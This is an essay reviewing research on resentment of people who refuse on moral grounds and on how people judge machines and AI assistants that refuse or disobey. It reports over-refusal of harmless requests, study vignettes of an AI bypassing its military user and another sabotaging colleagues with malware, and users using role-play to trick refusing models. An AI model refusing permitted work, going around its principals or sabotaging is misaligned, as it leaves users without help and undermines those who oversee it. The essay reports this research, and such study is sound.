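# Do people resent machines that refuse on principle the way they resent humans who do?

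## Why do people resent a person who refuses on principle?

A moral rebel refuses, on stated moral grounds, to do what others in the same situation have done. For example, an accountant might refuse to sign figures that the rest of the office has already signed. Most people admire this from a distance, but the colleagues who signed often don't. Psychologists use the term "do-gooder derogation" for putting down people who act from moral motives. They usually explain it by anticipated reproach, the expectation that someone who acted better would judge you badly, whether or not they say so.

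AI assistants refuse some requests, occasionally giving a moral reason, and it isn't obvious how people feel when this happens. They may feel resentment, meaning hostility towards an agent for what it did or for what they suppose it thinks. Or they may simply be frustrated at not getting what they wanted, as they would be with a jammed printer. No known experiment has repeated the classic human studies with a machine as the refuser, so any comparison has to start from how people react when another person refuses.

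Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) describe conflicting findings on how people react to moral objectors at work. Research on punishment suggests that an objection can reaffirm shared values and please witnesses, but an objector's colleagues are often complicit in what the objector opposes.

### Actors and onlookers

*The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) reports experiments that focus on the rater's own complicity. In the first, one group of participants, the actors, made a speech against their own opinion because the experimenter asked them to, though nobody forced them. They then rated another participant, invented by the researchers, who had either complied too or refused on principle. A second group, the onlookers, gave the same ratings without having made a speech.

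Onlookers liked the rebel more than the obedient person by 0.72 standard deviations, while actors liked the obedient person more by 1.19, according to the figures in Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*, a critical review of the paper. Psychologists usually call an effect above 0.8 large. But only 60 people remained in the analysis, about 15 in each of four groups, so these estimates are rough.

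The second experiment used a detective game. Participants read about three burglary suspects, two white men and a Black man called Steven Jones, and picked the likeliest culprit. The researchers had given Jones a criminal record and no alibi, and nearly everyone picked him. Participants then saw a form supposedly filled in by a fellow participant. *Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017) reports that the rebel's form read "I refuse to make a choice here", on the grounds that it was offensive to make a Black man the obvious suspect. Until they read that form, most participants presumably thought they had been solving a puzzle.

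People who had accused Jones gave the rebel an average rating of −0.67 and an obedient peer 0.50. Onlookers showed the opposite pattern, giving the rebel 0.98 and the obedient peer 0.12. With 49 people in the analysis, neither gap was statistically significant by itself (p = .10 and p = .21, where p is the chance of a gap at least that large if no real difference existed, and the usual cut-off is .05). The difference between the two groups' preferences was significant (p = .04). In a third experiment, with 117 men, the result for actors was clearer: they rated the obedient peer at 1.63 and the rebel at 0.53. Onlookers showed no reliable preference. The more consistent finding is that people who went along dislike the rebel. Onlookers' admiration for the rebel was significant only in the speech experiment.

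### What the refuser seems to think of you

In that third experiment, Monin and colleagues also asked participants how they thought the other person would feel about them. Actors expected the rebel to reject them, and this expectation statistically accounted for their own dislike, a pattern psychologists call mediation. This suggests that they disliked the rebel because they expected rejection, but they answered these questions after rating the rebel. People who already dislike a stranger may assume the feeling is mutual.

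Minson and Monin (2012), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, studied reproach more directly by asking what meat-eaters think of vegetarians, a real group rather than an invented rebel. Of 47 meat-eating students who wrote down the first three words that came to mind about vegetarians, 47% gave at least one negative word, and nearly all of these students criticized vegetarians' character, with words such as "preachy" and "self-righteous". Hardly anyone mentioned weakness or pallor. The students saw only a small moral gap between the two groups (0.32 points on a seven-point scale), but they expected vegetarians to see a much larger one (2.89 points). The more superior they thought vegetarians felt, the more negative their words were (a correlation of −.52).

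A correlation doesn't show what causes what, so Minson and Monin ran an experiment on 255 more meat-eaters. Half rated vegetarians on a list of traits and then said how moral they thought vegetarians would consider them. The other half did the same tasks in reverse order and rated vegetarians more negatively, averaging 3.79 rather than 3.62 on a seven-point scale. This is a small effect, about a third of a standard deviation, and threat may not explain it. The traits included "judgmental" and "conceited", and a person who has just imagined vegetarians' low opinion of him might rate them higher on those two without feeling threatened.

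Their follow-up survey is more useful for thinking about machines. Meat-eaters guessed that vegetarians would rate meat-eaters' morality at −1.14, but vegetarians actually rated it at −0.33. The reproach that people react to is largely imagined, so in principle a refuser that has no opinion of anyone could provoke the same reaction if people imagined that it had one.

Two further experiments tested other explanations for the dislike. Actors might run the rebel down only to keep up appearances, or they might find the objection silly because their first impression was that the task was harmless. The results counted against both explanations. The researchers also separated the principled stance from the act of rebelling, and both seemed to contribute to the dislike. People may therefore think somewhat less of a refuser even when no principle is involved, so dislike of a refusing machine would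 not by itself be evidence of moral resentment.

A moral reason for refusing adds to the resentment. In *The threat of moral refusers for one's self-concept* (Cramwinckel, van Dijk and colleagues, 2013), participants tasted a sausage and then met a supposed participant who had declined it for moral or non-moral reasons. The tasters disliked the moral refuser more and thought less of themselves after the encounter. Only the reason for refusing varied, so it's hard to attribute the difference to nonconformity.

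*When Do Morally Motivated Innovators Elicit Inspiration Instead of Irritation?* (Bolderdijk, Brouwer and Cornelissen, 2018) tested whether people judge someone who acts for a moral reason differently when they have declined to do the same thing themselves. The 214 participants read about Tim, a fictitious student who had signed a petition for grocery stores that sell food without packaging. Participants who had already declined to sign it themselves rated Tim 4.41 out of 7 if he signed for the sake of the environment and 5.08 if he signed to save money. Those who had never had the chance to sign rated him 5.65 if he signed for the environment and 4.98 if he signed to save money. Self-regard fell only among participants who had declined to sign and read that Tim did so for the environment.

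Tim didn't refuse anything, and the sample grew out of one author's Facebook page. The researchers also dropped the 19 people who agreed to sign but couldn't drop the onlookers who would have agreed, so the decliners and onlookers are not perfectly matched. Still, the comparison between the two Tims doesn't depend on that match, and the pattern is the same as in the burglary game.

If people resent a rebel because the rebel threatens their view of themselves as decent, then strengthening that view first should reduce the resentment. Monin and colleagues tested this in their fourth experiment. After accusing Jones, and before seeing the rebel's form, some participants spent eight minutes writing about a recent occasion when they had shown a quality that mattered to them, an exercise psychologists call self-affirmation. The rest listed what they had eaten lately. Participants who listed food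 liked the rebel much less than others who listed food liked an obedient peer, by 0.96 standard deviations. Those who did the self-affirmation exercise liked the rebel more than those who listed food did, by 1.30 standard deviations. But nobody did the exercise and then rated an obedient peer, so it may just have made people warmer towards everyone.

### How well the finding holds up

The self-affirmation experiment is also the one that other researchers tried to repeat, as part of the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, a joint effort to redo about a hundred published experiments. The replication ran online with 75 participants and failed by the project's standard because the three groups did not differ significantly (p = .147). Actors still rated the rebel below the obedient peer (0.27 against 0.98), a difference of roughly half a standard deviation in the original direction (p = .097).

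The replication may not have been a fair test. Bressan (2019), in *Confounds in “Failed” Replications*, found that the self-affirmation essays had a median length of 29 words, against 112 in the original study, so most people had probably rushed the exercise that was supposed to produce the effect. The "peer" was also typically 15 years older or younger than the participant. Bressan suggests that the behaviour of someone so unlike you may reflect less on you.

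FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a second failed replication. It comes from *Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023), a collection of 176 replications by graduate students at Stanford. Four of those student projects also went into the Reproducibility Project, so the two failures could well be the same experiment. Boyce and colleagues also found that experiments in social psychology, experiments with a single scenario, and laboratory experiments that students moved online all replicated less often than others, and the burglary game fits all three descriptions.

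Replication Index also criticizes the 2008 paper itself, arguing that its results vary too little for independent experiments, with p-values of .02 and .03 bunched just under the cut-off for significance. Across the first three experiments, bunching at least this tight would occur by chance about 5% of the time. This hints at selective reporting, but the evidence is weak because 5% is itself a borderline result.

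Two experiments are harder to explain because the resentment did not appear. Cramwinckel, Van den Bos and Dijk (2021), in *Evaluating others if they stand up for their moral convictions*, asked Dutch students who supported gay rights to write essays against them. The students complied, then read that someone else had refused on principle, and they thought well of the refuser. The samples, 207 and 204 people, were both larger than any in the 2008 paper. In the second experiment, the students did think less of themselves after encountering a moral refuser, at least if they believed the experimenter would read what they had written, but they did not take this out on the refuser.

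One possible reason is that the students knew from the start that they were writing against their convictions, so the refuser told them nothing new. In the burglary game, the rebel had to point out that the task was racist. But people in the 2008 speech experiment also knowingly argued against their own views, and those actors did dislike the rebel. Nobody has explained this discrepancy. The most likely reading is that actors' dislike of moral rebels is real but smaller than the first figures suggested, and that it depends on circumstances researchers can't yet specify.

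The evidence that self-affirmation has a protective effect is weaker. In its favour, people who had completed a task and then watched someone else quit it stopped claiming to be morally superior once they had reflected on a personal quality they valued. But *Self-affirmation and identity-driven political behavior* brings together experiments by several research teams, who consistently found that such exercises had little effect on political attitudes, though these may respond differently from resentment.

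### From going along to putting down

The explanation that Monin and his co-authors favour runs in five steps:

1. I go along with something questionable.
2. Another person, in the same position, refuses and gives a moral reason.
3. I take the refusal as a judgment of me.
4. My view of myself as a decent person suffers, which psychologists call self-threat.
5. I put the refuser down, and the judgment loses some of its sting.

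The steps don't always occur together. The Dutch students reached the fourth step but went no further. People can also skip the fourth. Monin (2007), in *Holier than me?*, gives the example of a driver who has no qualms about his large SUV but resents the sanctimony he detects in people with hybrid cars. Being looked down on is unpleasant even when you think the other person is wrong about the morals. For Monin, this is one of three ways a better-behaved person can hurt us. The other two are making us think we are worse people and making us doubt whether we acted rightly. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel interprets the last step, derogation, as defending a low standard that everybody shares.

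If a refusing robot threatened people's self-image the way a refusing human does, people who had already done what it refused to do should dislike it more than onlookers would. If both groups disliked it equally, self-threat would be the wrong explanation, and a simple belief that robots should follow orders would be a better one.

The dislike would also depend on the refusal being moral, meaning that the refuser justifies it by saying the act is wrong rather than by citing inability, missing information or a rule. An assistant that declines to write a fake review because the review would deceive buyers should then provoke more hostility than one that declines because it can't open the file, even though the user gets no review in either case.

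If people resent the machine because they expect it to judge them, those who think it looks down on them should like it least. Prompting people to consider its opinion of them should also increase their resentment, as a similar prompt did with the meat-eaters.

If people resent a machine that refuses for the same reason they resent a person who does, they should dislike it less after self-affirmation, such as writing for eight minutes about their own generosity. That exercise shouldn't reduce annoyance at a product that doesn't work. But the evidence that self-affirmation reduces resentment of people who refuse is shaky, so failing to find the effect with a machine would prove little.

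The third step is the most doubtful for a machine, because people can feel judged only by something that has opinions or seems to. Psychologists use the term mind perception for how much capacity to think and act (agency) and to feel (experience) people attribute to something. Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Both could make a machine's refusal feel more like a person's. Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human's judgment over a machine's, even when the machine's is at least as good. It could lower people's opinion of a refusing machine for reasons unrelated to the refusal, so an experiment would need a machine that complies as well as one that refuses.

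### A refusing peer and a refusing assistant

The rebel in the burglary game is a fellow participant who tells the experimenter he won't do a task that you have already done. Because you have already given your answer, his refusal can damage only your opinion of yourself. The experiment is informative because frustration over a blocked goal can't explain any resentment you feel toward him.

An AI assistant usually refuses a request that you made. If you ask it for a fake review and it declines, you may be irritated because you don't have the review. You also may not have done anything questionable yet, beyond asking. But any judgment you hear in the refusal is more personal, because the assistant is answering you about something you wanted, whereas the rebel never mentioned you. So the assistant's refusal adds frustration and makes the reproach more pointed, and a user's bad mood doesn't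 show how much each contributes. A closer match to the classic studies would be a copywriter who has written the fake review herself and then learns that the office's AI system had turned down the same job.

Even then, the machine might not count as a peer. Monin notes that people who are superior to us threaten us most when they resemble us, and that we can dismiss those who don't as irrelevant. The clerk at the next desk had the same boss and the same rent to pay as you, so his refusal is evidence that you could have refused too. An AI system has no rent to pay, so its refusal may be weaker evidence. Bressan suspects that an age gap of 15 years is enough to weaken the effect of a rebel's example. If so, the gap between a person and a piece of software could weaken it much more.

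## How do onlookers judge a machine that disobeys, compared with a person who does?

In the experiments that compare a disobedient machine with a disobedient person, the participants are onlookers. They read a short story in which a human or a machine is under orders, learn what it did, and judge the decision. They haven't done anything questionable themselves, so they have little reason to feel reproached. These experiments can show whether people mind disobedience more when it comes from a machine. If they do, a machine that refuses could be unpopular even with people who don't feel judged by it.

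### The pilot and the drone

Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz took the scenario for *AI in the Sky* from a war film. Terrorists are about to carry out a suicide bombing, and commanders have approved a missile strike that would stop them but might kill a child. In each version, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launches the missile or cancels the strike. Each of the 720 participants read one version, said whether the decision was morally wrong, and rated how much blame the agent deserved on a scale from 0 to 100.

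Of those who read about the pilot, 26% thought he was wrong to cancel and 15% thought he was wrong to launch. For the two machines combined, 20% objected to cancelling and 28% to launching. Participants also blamed the pilot more than the machines for cancelling, by 0.28 standard deviations, and slightly less for launching, by 0.16. These differences are small, but a second study with 549 people again found that people judged the pilot more harshly than the AI for cancelling.

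To check whether people think a human has a stronger duty to launch, the researchers asked participants in the later studies what the agent ought to do before telling them what it did. Between 80% and 83% favoured launching, whichever of the three agents they were reading about. Participants treated the agents differently only when they assigned blame.

Malle and colleagues think the chain of command explains it. A pilot who launches can say he was following orders, which partly excuses him even if the child dies, while a pilot who cancels has disobeyed his commanders. People seem to see a machine as less a part of that hierarchy, so its orders don't excuse it much when it launches, and its disobedience doesn't count against it as much when it cancels. This is a little surprising, since one might expect people to see a drone as more bound by orders than a man.

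The third study tested this explanation by giving the pilot more independence from his commanders. In one version, he checked in with them and they gave him full authority to decide. Participants blamed the ordinary pilot over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed the authorised pilot only 8.5 points more. That reduction was just short of statistical significance (p = .07). The researchers also deleted the word "autonomous" from all but the first mention of the drone, and participants then judged the drone and the pilot about the same. Both results are consistent with the explanation but don't establish it.

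Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, suggest that people judge the two differently partly because they can imagine being the pilot, and so can think of justifications for him, but can't imagine being the machine.

Before analysing the first study, the researchers excluded everyone whose written explanations denied that a machine can make moral decisions, with remarks such as "it's a machine". This removed 29% of the people who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone. Most of those excluded had given the machine little or no blame. Excluding them made sense for a study of moral judgment, and the researchers say it doesn't affect the comparison between cancelling and launching. But it matters for the question of resentment, because about half of the people who read about the drone may have thought it no more blameworthy for cancelling a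 strike than a missile is for failing to go off.

### The nurse who won't use force

Most readers of the missile story wanted the agent to go along with its commanders. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues wrote a story in which obedience is much less attractive. In 2035, a patient refuses to take his medicine. A doctor has told the nurse to make sure he takes it, because he might otherwise be in danger, but the nurse has information suggesting that the medicine isn't strictly necessary. The nurse, either a human or an advanced robot, then medicates the patient by force or disobeys the doctor and leaves the patient alone.

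The researchers ran four experiments with this story, involving 2,150 participants in total. Participants rated the nurse's decision on ten items, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 7. The table gives the number of people in each analysis and how far the robot scored below the human when both used force.

| Participants | What else the researchers varied | Robot's shortfall when it used force |
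|---|---|---|
| 135 visitors to a Finnish library | Nothing | 0.97 |
| 981 people online | Whether the nurse was competent | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not |
| 267 visitors to a Helsinki library | Whether the patient died the next day | 0.56 if he lived, 0.70 if he died |
| 500 people online | Whether the doctor was a human or an AI | 1.44 |

When the nurse disobeyed, this shortfall disappeared, and participants generally approved of the robot about as much as the human. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray documented a general dislike of machines making such decisions. This result is hard to reconcile with that dislike, which should lower the robot's score whatever it decides.

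The second experiment tested whether people rated the robot lower because they assumed it was bad at its job. An added sentence described the nurse either as precise and praised by colleagues or as constantly making mistakes. Participants rated competent nurses higher, but in both versions they still rated the robot lower than the human for using force.

In the same experiment, the researchers unexpectedly found that participants preferred an incompetent human nurse to obey the doctor, by 0.35 points, even though obeying meant using force. Participants didn't apply this standard to the robot, and they judged an incompetent robot that disobeyed more leniently than an incompetent human who did the same. A follow-up that made the nurse likeable or unlikeable similarly found that participants preferred unlikeable humans to follow orders. Laakasuo and colleagues can't explain why participants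 treated the robot differently. One guess is that onlookers think a person who overrules a doctor is claiming to know better, and want her to have earned that claim, but don't think a robot is claiming this when it disobeys. If so, a machine's refusal might seem less presumptuous than a person's.

In the third experiment, the patient was either unchanged the next day or had died of a sudden illness, though the story didn't say the nurse's decision had caused his death. Participants thought less of the nurse, human or robot, when the patient died, whatever the nurse had decided. They still rated the robot lower than the human for using force.

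The last experiment replaced the human doctor with an AI in half the stories. Participants approved of disobedience more when the order came from an AI, and most of all when a robot nurse disobeyed an AI doctor. They may give some weight to a human's authority over a machine, but not enough to turn them against the robot nurse that disobeyed a human doctor.

In every version, disobeying meant leaving the patient alone and obeying meant using force on him, so participants may have been approving of gentleness rather than of a robot's disobedience, as the researchers acknowledge. A story in which the doctor forbids the medicine and the nurse forces it on the patient anyway would separate the two, but none of the experiments included one.

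The researchers also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, about a robot that used force. Some thought a human nurse would be worse, because she would know what she was doing. Many others said a human could at least explain herself, or go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant. This may partly explain why obedience counts against the robot. A nurse who carries out an unpleasant order might have thought about it first, but the residents saw the robot as a cold machine that nobody could negotiate with.

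Across the two sets of experiments, onlookers judged a disobedient machine no more harshly than a disobedient person, and sometimes less harshly. They blamed the machine less when they wanted the agent to obey, and approved of both about equally when they preferred disobedience. The two sets are only loosely comparable because one team measured blame and the other a broader moral approval.

People can still disapprove of a machine that defies its user. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, showed 28 people a mock conversation in which an AI completes a weather analysis for a military user, then bypasses the user and sends it to high-ranking superiors. The AI explains that its analysis is superior and that the commander's approval is "inconsequential". This was one of seven conversations, each written to show an AI violating a different moral value, in this case respect for authority.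 Across the seven, people's objections mostly matched the intended violation. However, the AI didn't refuse to do anything, and its contempt for the commander may have offended people more than its insubordination did. The study also had no human version, and people would probably have disapproved of a junior officer who talked like that too.

In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) asked people to rate robots that refused unsafe orders, such as lifting a crate that was too heavy. Participants put the most trust in a robot that offered a safer alternative, but this study also had no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether they would have responded the same way to a warehouse worker.

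### Do people hold machines to a different standard?

"Human-robot asymmetry" is the tendency to judge the same decision differently depending on whether a human or a machine makes it. Its direction varies. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz used a dilemma in which an agent can sacrifice one person to save four, and found that people blamed robots more for doing nothing and humans more for acting. In the missile story, however, the human drew extra blame for holding back. So people don't seem to have a fixed rule that machines should act or that they should hold back.

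The largest recent set of experiments concerns end-of-life care. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, ran eight experiments with 5,837 people. In the basic scenario, a patient has been in a coma for five years and will almost certainly never wake up. A human doctor or a robot doctor either turns off his life support or keeps it on. In both an English-language sample and a Czech one, participants approved less of the robot than of the human for turning off life support. The gap disappeared when the doctor kept the patient alive, and also in a separate experiment in which the doctor carried out a conscious patient's request to die.

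In other versions, one agent recommended the decision and another carried it out, and participants objected to the AI in either role. They objected partly because they believed AI is less competent and less able to explain itself. But the researchers say that none of their hypotheses held up consistently and that they gave up testing a theory, so these results are best treated as describing where the gap appears.

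The map resembles the nursing results. In both cases, people penalised the machine when it did something drastic to a patient who hadn't asked for it, but treated it like a human when it left the patient as he was. A refusal usually leaves things as they are, so if this pattern extends beyond hospitals, which nobody has established, onlookers should judge a refusing machine about as they would a refusing person.

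Experiments on ordinary wrongdoing are even less consistent with a general bias against machines. Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, took wrongs that people had seen an AI commit and wrote nearly identical versions in which a human committed them. Participants judged the human's behaviour to be more wrong, more intentional and more blameworthy, and often explained that the AI had only done what someone programmed it to do. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed it, and that the difference was about the same for humans and machines.

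People do hold robots to stricter standards in some rescue stories. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, a set of eight experiments with 3,752 people, reports that participants judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent accident victim than for saving the two people who had caused the accident. Laakasuo and colleagues note that people found it acceptable for a human lifeguard to save the two. The evidence as a whole gives no simple answer about whether people are stricter with machines, and findings about one act are a poor guide to how people will judge another.

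### When one AI's conduct affects the reputation of the rest

People also generalize differently from one AI's misconduct than from one person's. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) had 684 people read about an assistant called Ezal, which some believed was human and others believed was an AI. In one version, Ezal deliberately downloads malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind, which gets colleagues into trouble. In the other, Ezal downloads ordinary software and nothing much happens. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely AIs or humans in general were to act immorally.

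Reading about the AI's sabotage raised the rating for AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61 and made people think that AIs deserved less moral concern. Reading about the human's sabotage barely changed the rating for humans in general (4.15, compared with 4.05 without the sabotage). The researchers suspect that people see AIs as similar to one another but know from experience how much humans vary. In an earlier experiment that asked about narrower groups, a human personal assistant's misconduct did lower people's opinion of personal assistants, much as a chatbot's misconduct lowered their opinion of chatbots.

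The phrase "double standard" can mislead here. The AI's misconduct changed participants' opinions more than the human's did, but even after reading about the sabotage, they thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally than humans in general.

If people regard an AI's refusal as misbehaviour, they might hold it against AI systems in general, whereas an accountant who won't sign the figures may become unpopular at the office without anyone thinking less of accountants. But refusing on principle is very different from sabotage, and many onlookers would call it good behaviour. Manoli and colleagues compared misconduct only with neutral conduct, so their experiments don't show whether one AI's good deed improves the reputation of other AIs.

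There is generally less evidence about good conduct. People approved of the disobedient robot nurse about as much as the human one, and the same was true of the robot doctor that kept Andy alive. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 people preferred AI more for making sure that others follow moral rules than for making moral decisions (average ratings of 46.9 and 34.5). Those who considered the first role were more likely to mention that AI has no ulterior motives. This could help a machine that refuses, since people often suspect that a human who takes a moral stand wants to look good. But an assistant that calls a request wrong may seem to be making a moral decision of its own, which is the role people liked less.

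### Why approval from onlookers proves little

These findings don't show that people would take a machine's refusal well if they were involved. Onlookers in the 2008 speech experiment admired the human rebel too, but the people who had gone along disliked him. If the experimenters had asked only the onlookers, they would have concluded that people like moral rebels. Concluding from the nursing experiments that people like disobedient robots could be the same mistake. A nurse who had forced medicine on a patient that morning, and then watched a robot refuse to do it, might feel very differently from a library visitor reading about the robot.

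The ratings also measure only part of resentment. Participants judged whether a decision was right or how much blame it deserved, whereas the 2008 experiments asked people how much they liked the rebel. You can agree that a colleague did the right thing and still dislike her, so even if a person involved morally approved of the robot, he might still resent it.

These stories also differ from everyday refusals by AI assistants in who is refused. The robot nurse defied an absent doctor for the sake of the patient in front of it, and readers could easily take the patient's side. When an assistant refuses a request, it frustrates the user. A closer comparison would be a robot that refuses to do what the patient himself wants.

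Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank. In one case, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who can't fetch things for herself, tells her care robot to bring her a drink against her doctor's advice. In another, Jack, who is severely obese and has had a stroke, asks for junk food. More than three quarters of the 325 respondents said the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it. Fewer than half said so if someone else owned it. Of those who thought the robot should always obey a patient who owned it, almost half thought it should never obey one who didn't. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

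Respondents chose to take part in this web poll, so the percentages may not be typical of the public. Refusing Emma a drink is also closer to protecting her from herself than to refusing to help wrong somebody else. Still, the shift with ownership suggests a source of anger that doesn't arise with human refusers, since nobody owns a colleague who won't sign the accounts. One respondent wrote that people "should be able to do whatever they want with their property." A robot's owner may feel that it has no business refusing, whether or not he thinks it looks down on him. The poll doesn't show how strong that feeling would be, because respondents judged what the robot should do, not how Emma would react when it came back without the drink.

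## What do users feel and do when an AI assistant turns them down?

The refused drink in the care-robot poll was hypothetical, but people who use AI assistants meet real refusals, and many have left a record of how they responded. On the website Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, reads replies from two AI models side by side, and votes for the better one or declares a tie.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these contests. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a language model to sort the rest; it was 88% accurate in tests. He called a refusal "ethical" if it came from concerns about safety, legality or appropriateness, and "technical" if the model lacked the information or ability to help, as when a user asks for today's gold price.

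| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the rival reply was an ordinary answer, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals 4%. After controlling for which models were competing, how long the replies were, how closely they matched the request, and whether the rival had also refused, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21. The 37-point drop is larger than the gap in the table, probably because when one model refuses a request, the other often does too, which inflates the raw win rate.

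So users dislike both kinds of refusal, and ethical ones considerably more. This difference isn't clear evidence of resentment, because Pasch's ethical category is broader than moral refusal. In one of his examples, the assistant responds to "How do I hack a computer?" by only apologising and saying it can't help. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), however, argues that refusals carry moral judgments because they reflect values that developers build in or that models learn. A user may well take a bare apology as such a judgment, or just as a company protecting itself.

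The two kinds of refusal are also responses to different requests. Someone who asks for the gold price may already suspect that the model can't look it up, but someone who asks for a rude joke knows that it could write one.

An automated moderation tool rated about 70% of the requests that drew an ethical refusal as harmless, including lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Ethical refusals won 7% of the time on these requests and 11% of the time on the ones the tool flagged. If refusals hurt because they expose bad conduct, they should win less often when the request really was bad, but they won slightly more often. This is only weak evidence against the self-threat explanation, because both models are more likely to refuse a harmful request, and the contest then often ends in a tie. Still, users may be reacting more as people do to a false accusation than to a fair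 one.

### What users do next

Users lose nothing by voting against a refusal, and they may go on using the assistant happily. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, looked at whether people stop talking to the assistant after it refuses. People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever reply they get, so comparing conversations with and without a refusal would be misleading. With Koala-13b, an early open model, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked for.

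His method relies on the fact that language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal in one conversation and an answer in another. In one set of logs, ten conversations opened with an identical request for a story in which a character from the film *Encanto* hypnotises her cousin. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and complied once. If chance decided which conversation got the answer, the logs contain something close to an experiment that nobody had to run. The analysis goes as follows:

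1. Collect real conversations and keep those whose opening request carries at least a slight risk according to a moderation tool, since that is where most refusals occur.
2. Have an AI model label whether the first reply is a refusal, and record whether the user writes again.
3. Convert each request into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that requests with similar content have similar lists, and add the risk score.
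4. Use these numbers to estimate how likely each request was to meet a refusal, and how likely its author was to write again after either kind of reply.
5. Compare what users did with these estimates, giving extra weight to answered requests that closely resemble refused ones. The average difference is the effect of a refusal on the people who got one.

One of the *Encanto* users, for instance, left after the model refused. The method estimated a 29% chance that this user would have written again if the model had complied, so the conversation counts towards the estimate of how much refusals discourage users from continuing.

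These results assume that nothing else about a request affects both the model's reply and the user's decision to stay. A revealing phrase not captured in the data could affect both. Kireyev calculates that, to overturn the result in six of his main samples, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal. The results in his other main samples are less secure.

Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in 19 samples. Thirteen of the samples had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those, a refusal cut the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The losses look small partly because many people leave after one reply anyway. His figures imply that in those seven samples, refusals drove away between a quarter and a half of the users who would otherwise have continued.

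These conversations date from April 2023 to July 2025, which makes them old by AI standards. The loss was largest, at 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. It was 13.4 points for the version released that November and 9.8 for the one released in January 2024. GPT-4.1 mini, the newest model in the logs, showed almost no effect. Refusals may have become less annoying, or users may have got used to them. The logs also come from free research sites that attract enthusiasts and people testing the models' limits, so the range of 3 to 17 points is not a reliable estimate for today's assistants.

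Kireyev counted refusals on grounds of safety, policy and inability together, so his estimates don't show whether moral refusals drive more people away. He also had an AI model sort 3,046 messages from users who stayed after a refusal. Excluding blank messages, 58% repeated or rephrased the request. Another 20% tried to trick the model into complying, for example by telling it to play a character without rules, compared with 6.5% of messages sent after the model had complied. Complaints were about eight times as common after a refusal as after the model complied, but far more users tried again than complained.

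In the GPT-3.5 Turbo sample, 41% of the messages after a refusal were blank. A blank message made the model try again, and it often wrote what it had just refused to write. Sending one is more like retrying a machine than quarrelling with someone who has insulted you.

Users can also take the request elsewhere. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, modelled choices on the same voting site, by then called LMArena. They found that proprietary models gave better answers overall but refused more, which allowed weaker open models to compete for risky requests. People will evidently accept a worse assistant if it does what they ask, even when they don't feel insulted by a refusal.

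### The cost of getting no answer

Every refusal leaves the user without what they wanted. We need to know how much people dislike a refusal with no moral content before we can tell how much a moral reason adds to that dislike.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how 599 people in the United States reacted when an AI system declined to answer. Each participant saw 18 factual questions, such as whether American lawyers can lie on a client's behalf, along with prepared replies from the system, some correct and some false. In four of the five groups, the system declined to answer two or four of the questions. In half of those groups it gave a reason, either that it hadn't found enough information or that the information conflicted. The researchers had chosen the questions, so participants had little reason to feel judged.

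Participants rated their satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5, giving correct answers about 3.8, false answers about 3.0, and unexplained refusals only 1.2. Giving a reason raised the rating for refusals to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but only to 1.4 when there were four, an increase that wasn't statistically significant.

People much preferred false answers to refusals, even though they could partly tell that something was wrong with the false answers. They rated the accuracy of false answers at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for correct ones. The 3.1 rating suggests that many people half believed the false answers, so this was not a preference for answers they knew were false.

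In these ratings, a refusal to answer an ordinary factual question already scores close to the bottom of the scale, so a moral refusal could hardly score much lower, however much people resented it. A general question about satisfaction is therefore a poor way to detect resentment.

Pasch's votes are more compatible with a difference. Replies did 21 points worse when they refused for technical reasons and 37 points worse when they refused for ethical ones, so over half of the penalty for an ethical refusal may come simply from not helping. The other 16 points are a rough estimate of the moral part. That estimate may be too low, because technical refusals make a model look incompetent and ethical ones needn't, or too high, because users have more reason to be annoyed with a model that could have helped and didn't.

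In the same data, some replies raised an ethical concern but did the task anyway. One opened with a disclaimer about not encouraging gambling, then gave the user the betting formulas they wanted. Such replies were 7 points less likely to win than ordinary answers of the same length, compared with 10 points for replies that did the task with a technical caveat. So when users got their answer, a moral remark bothered them no more than a remark about the model's limitations.

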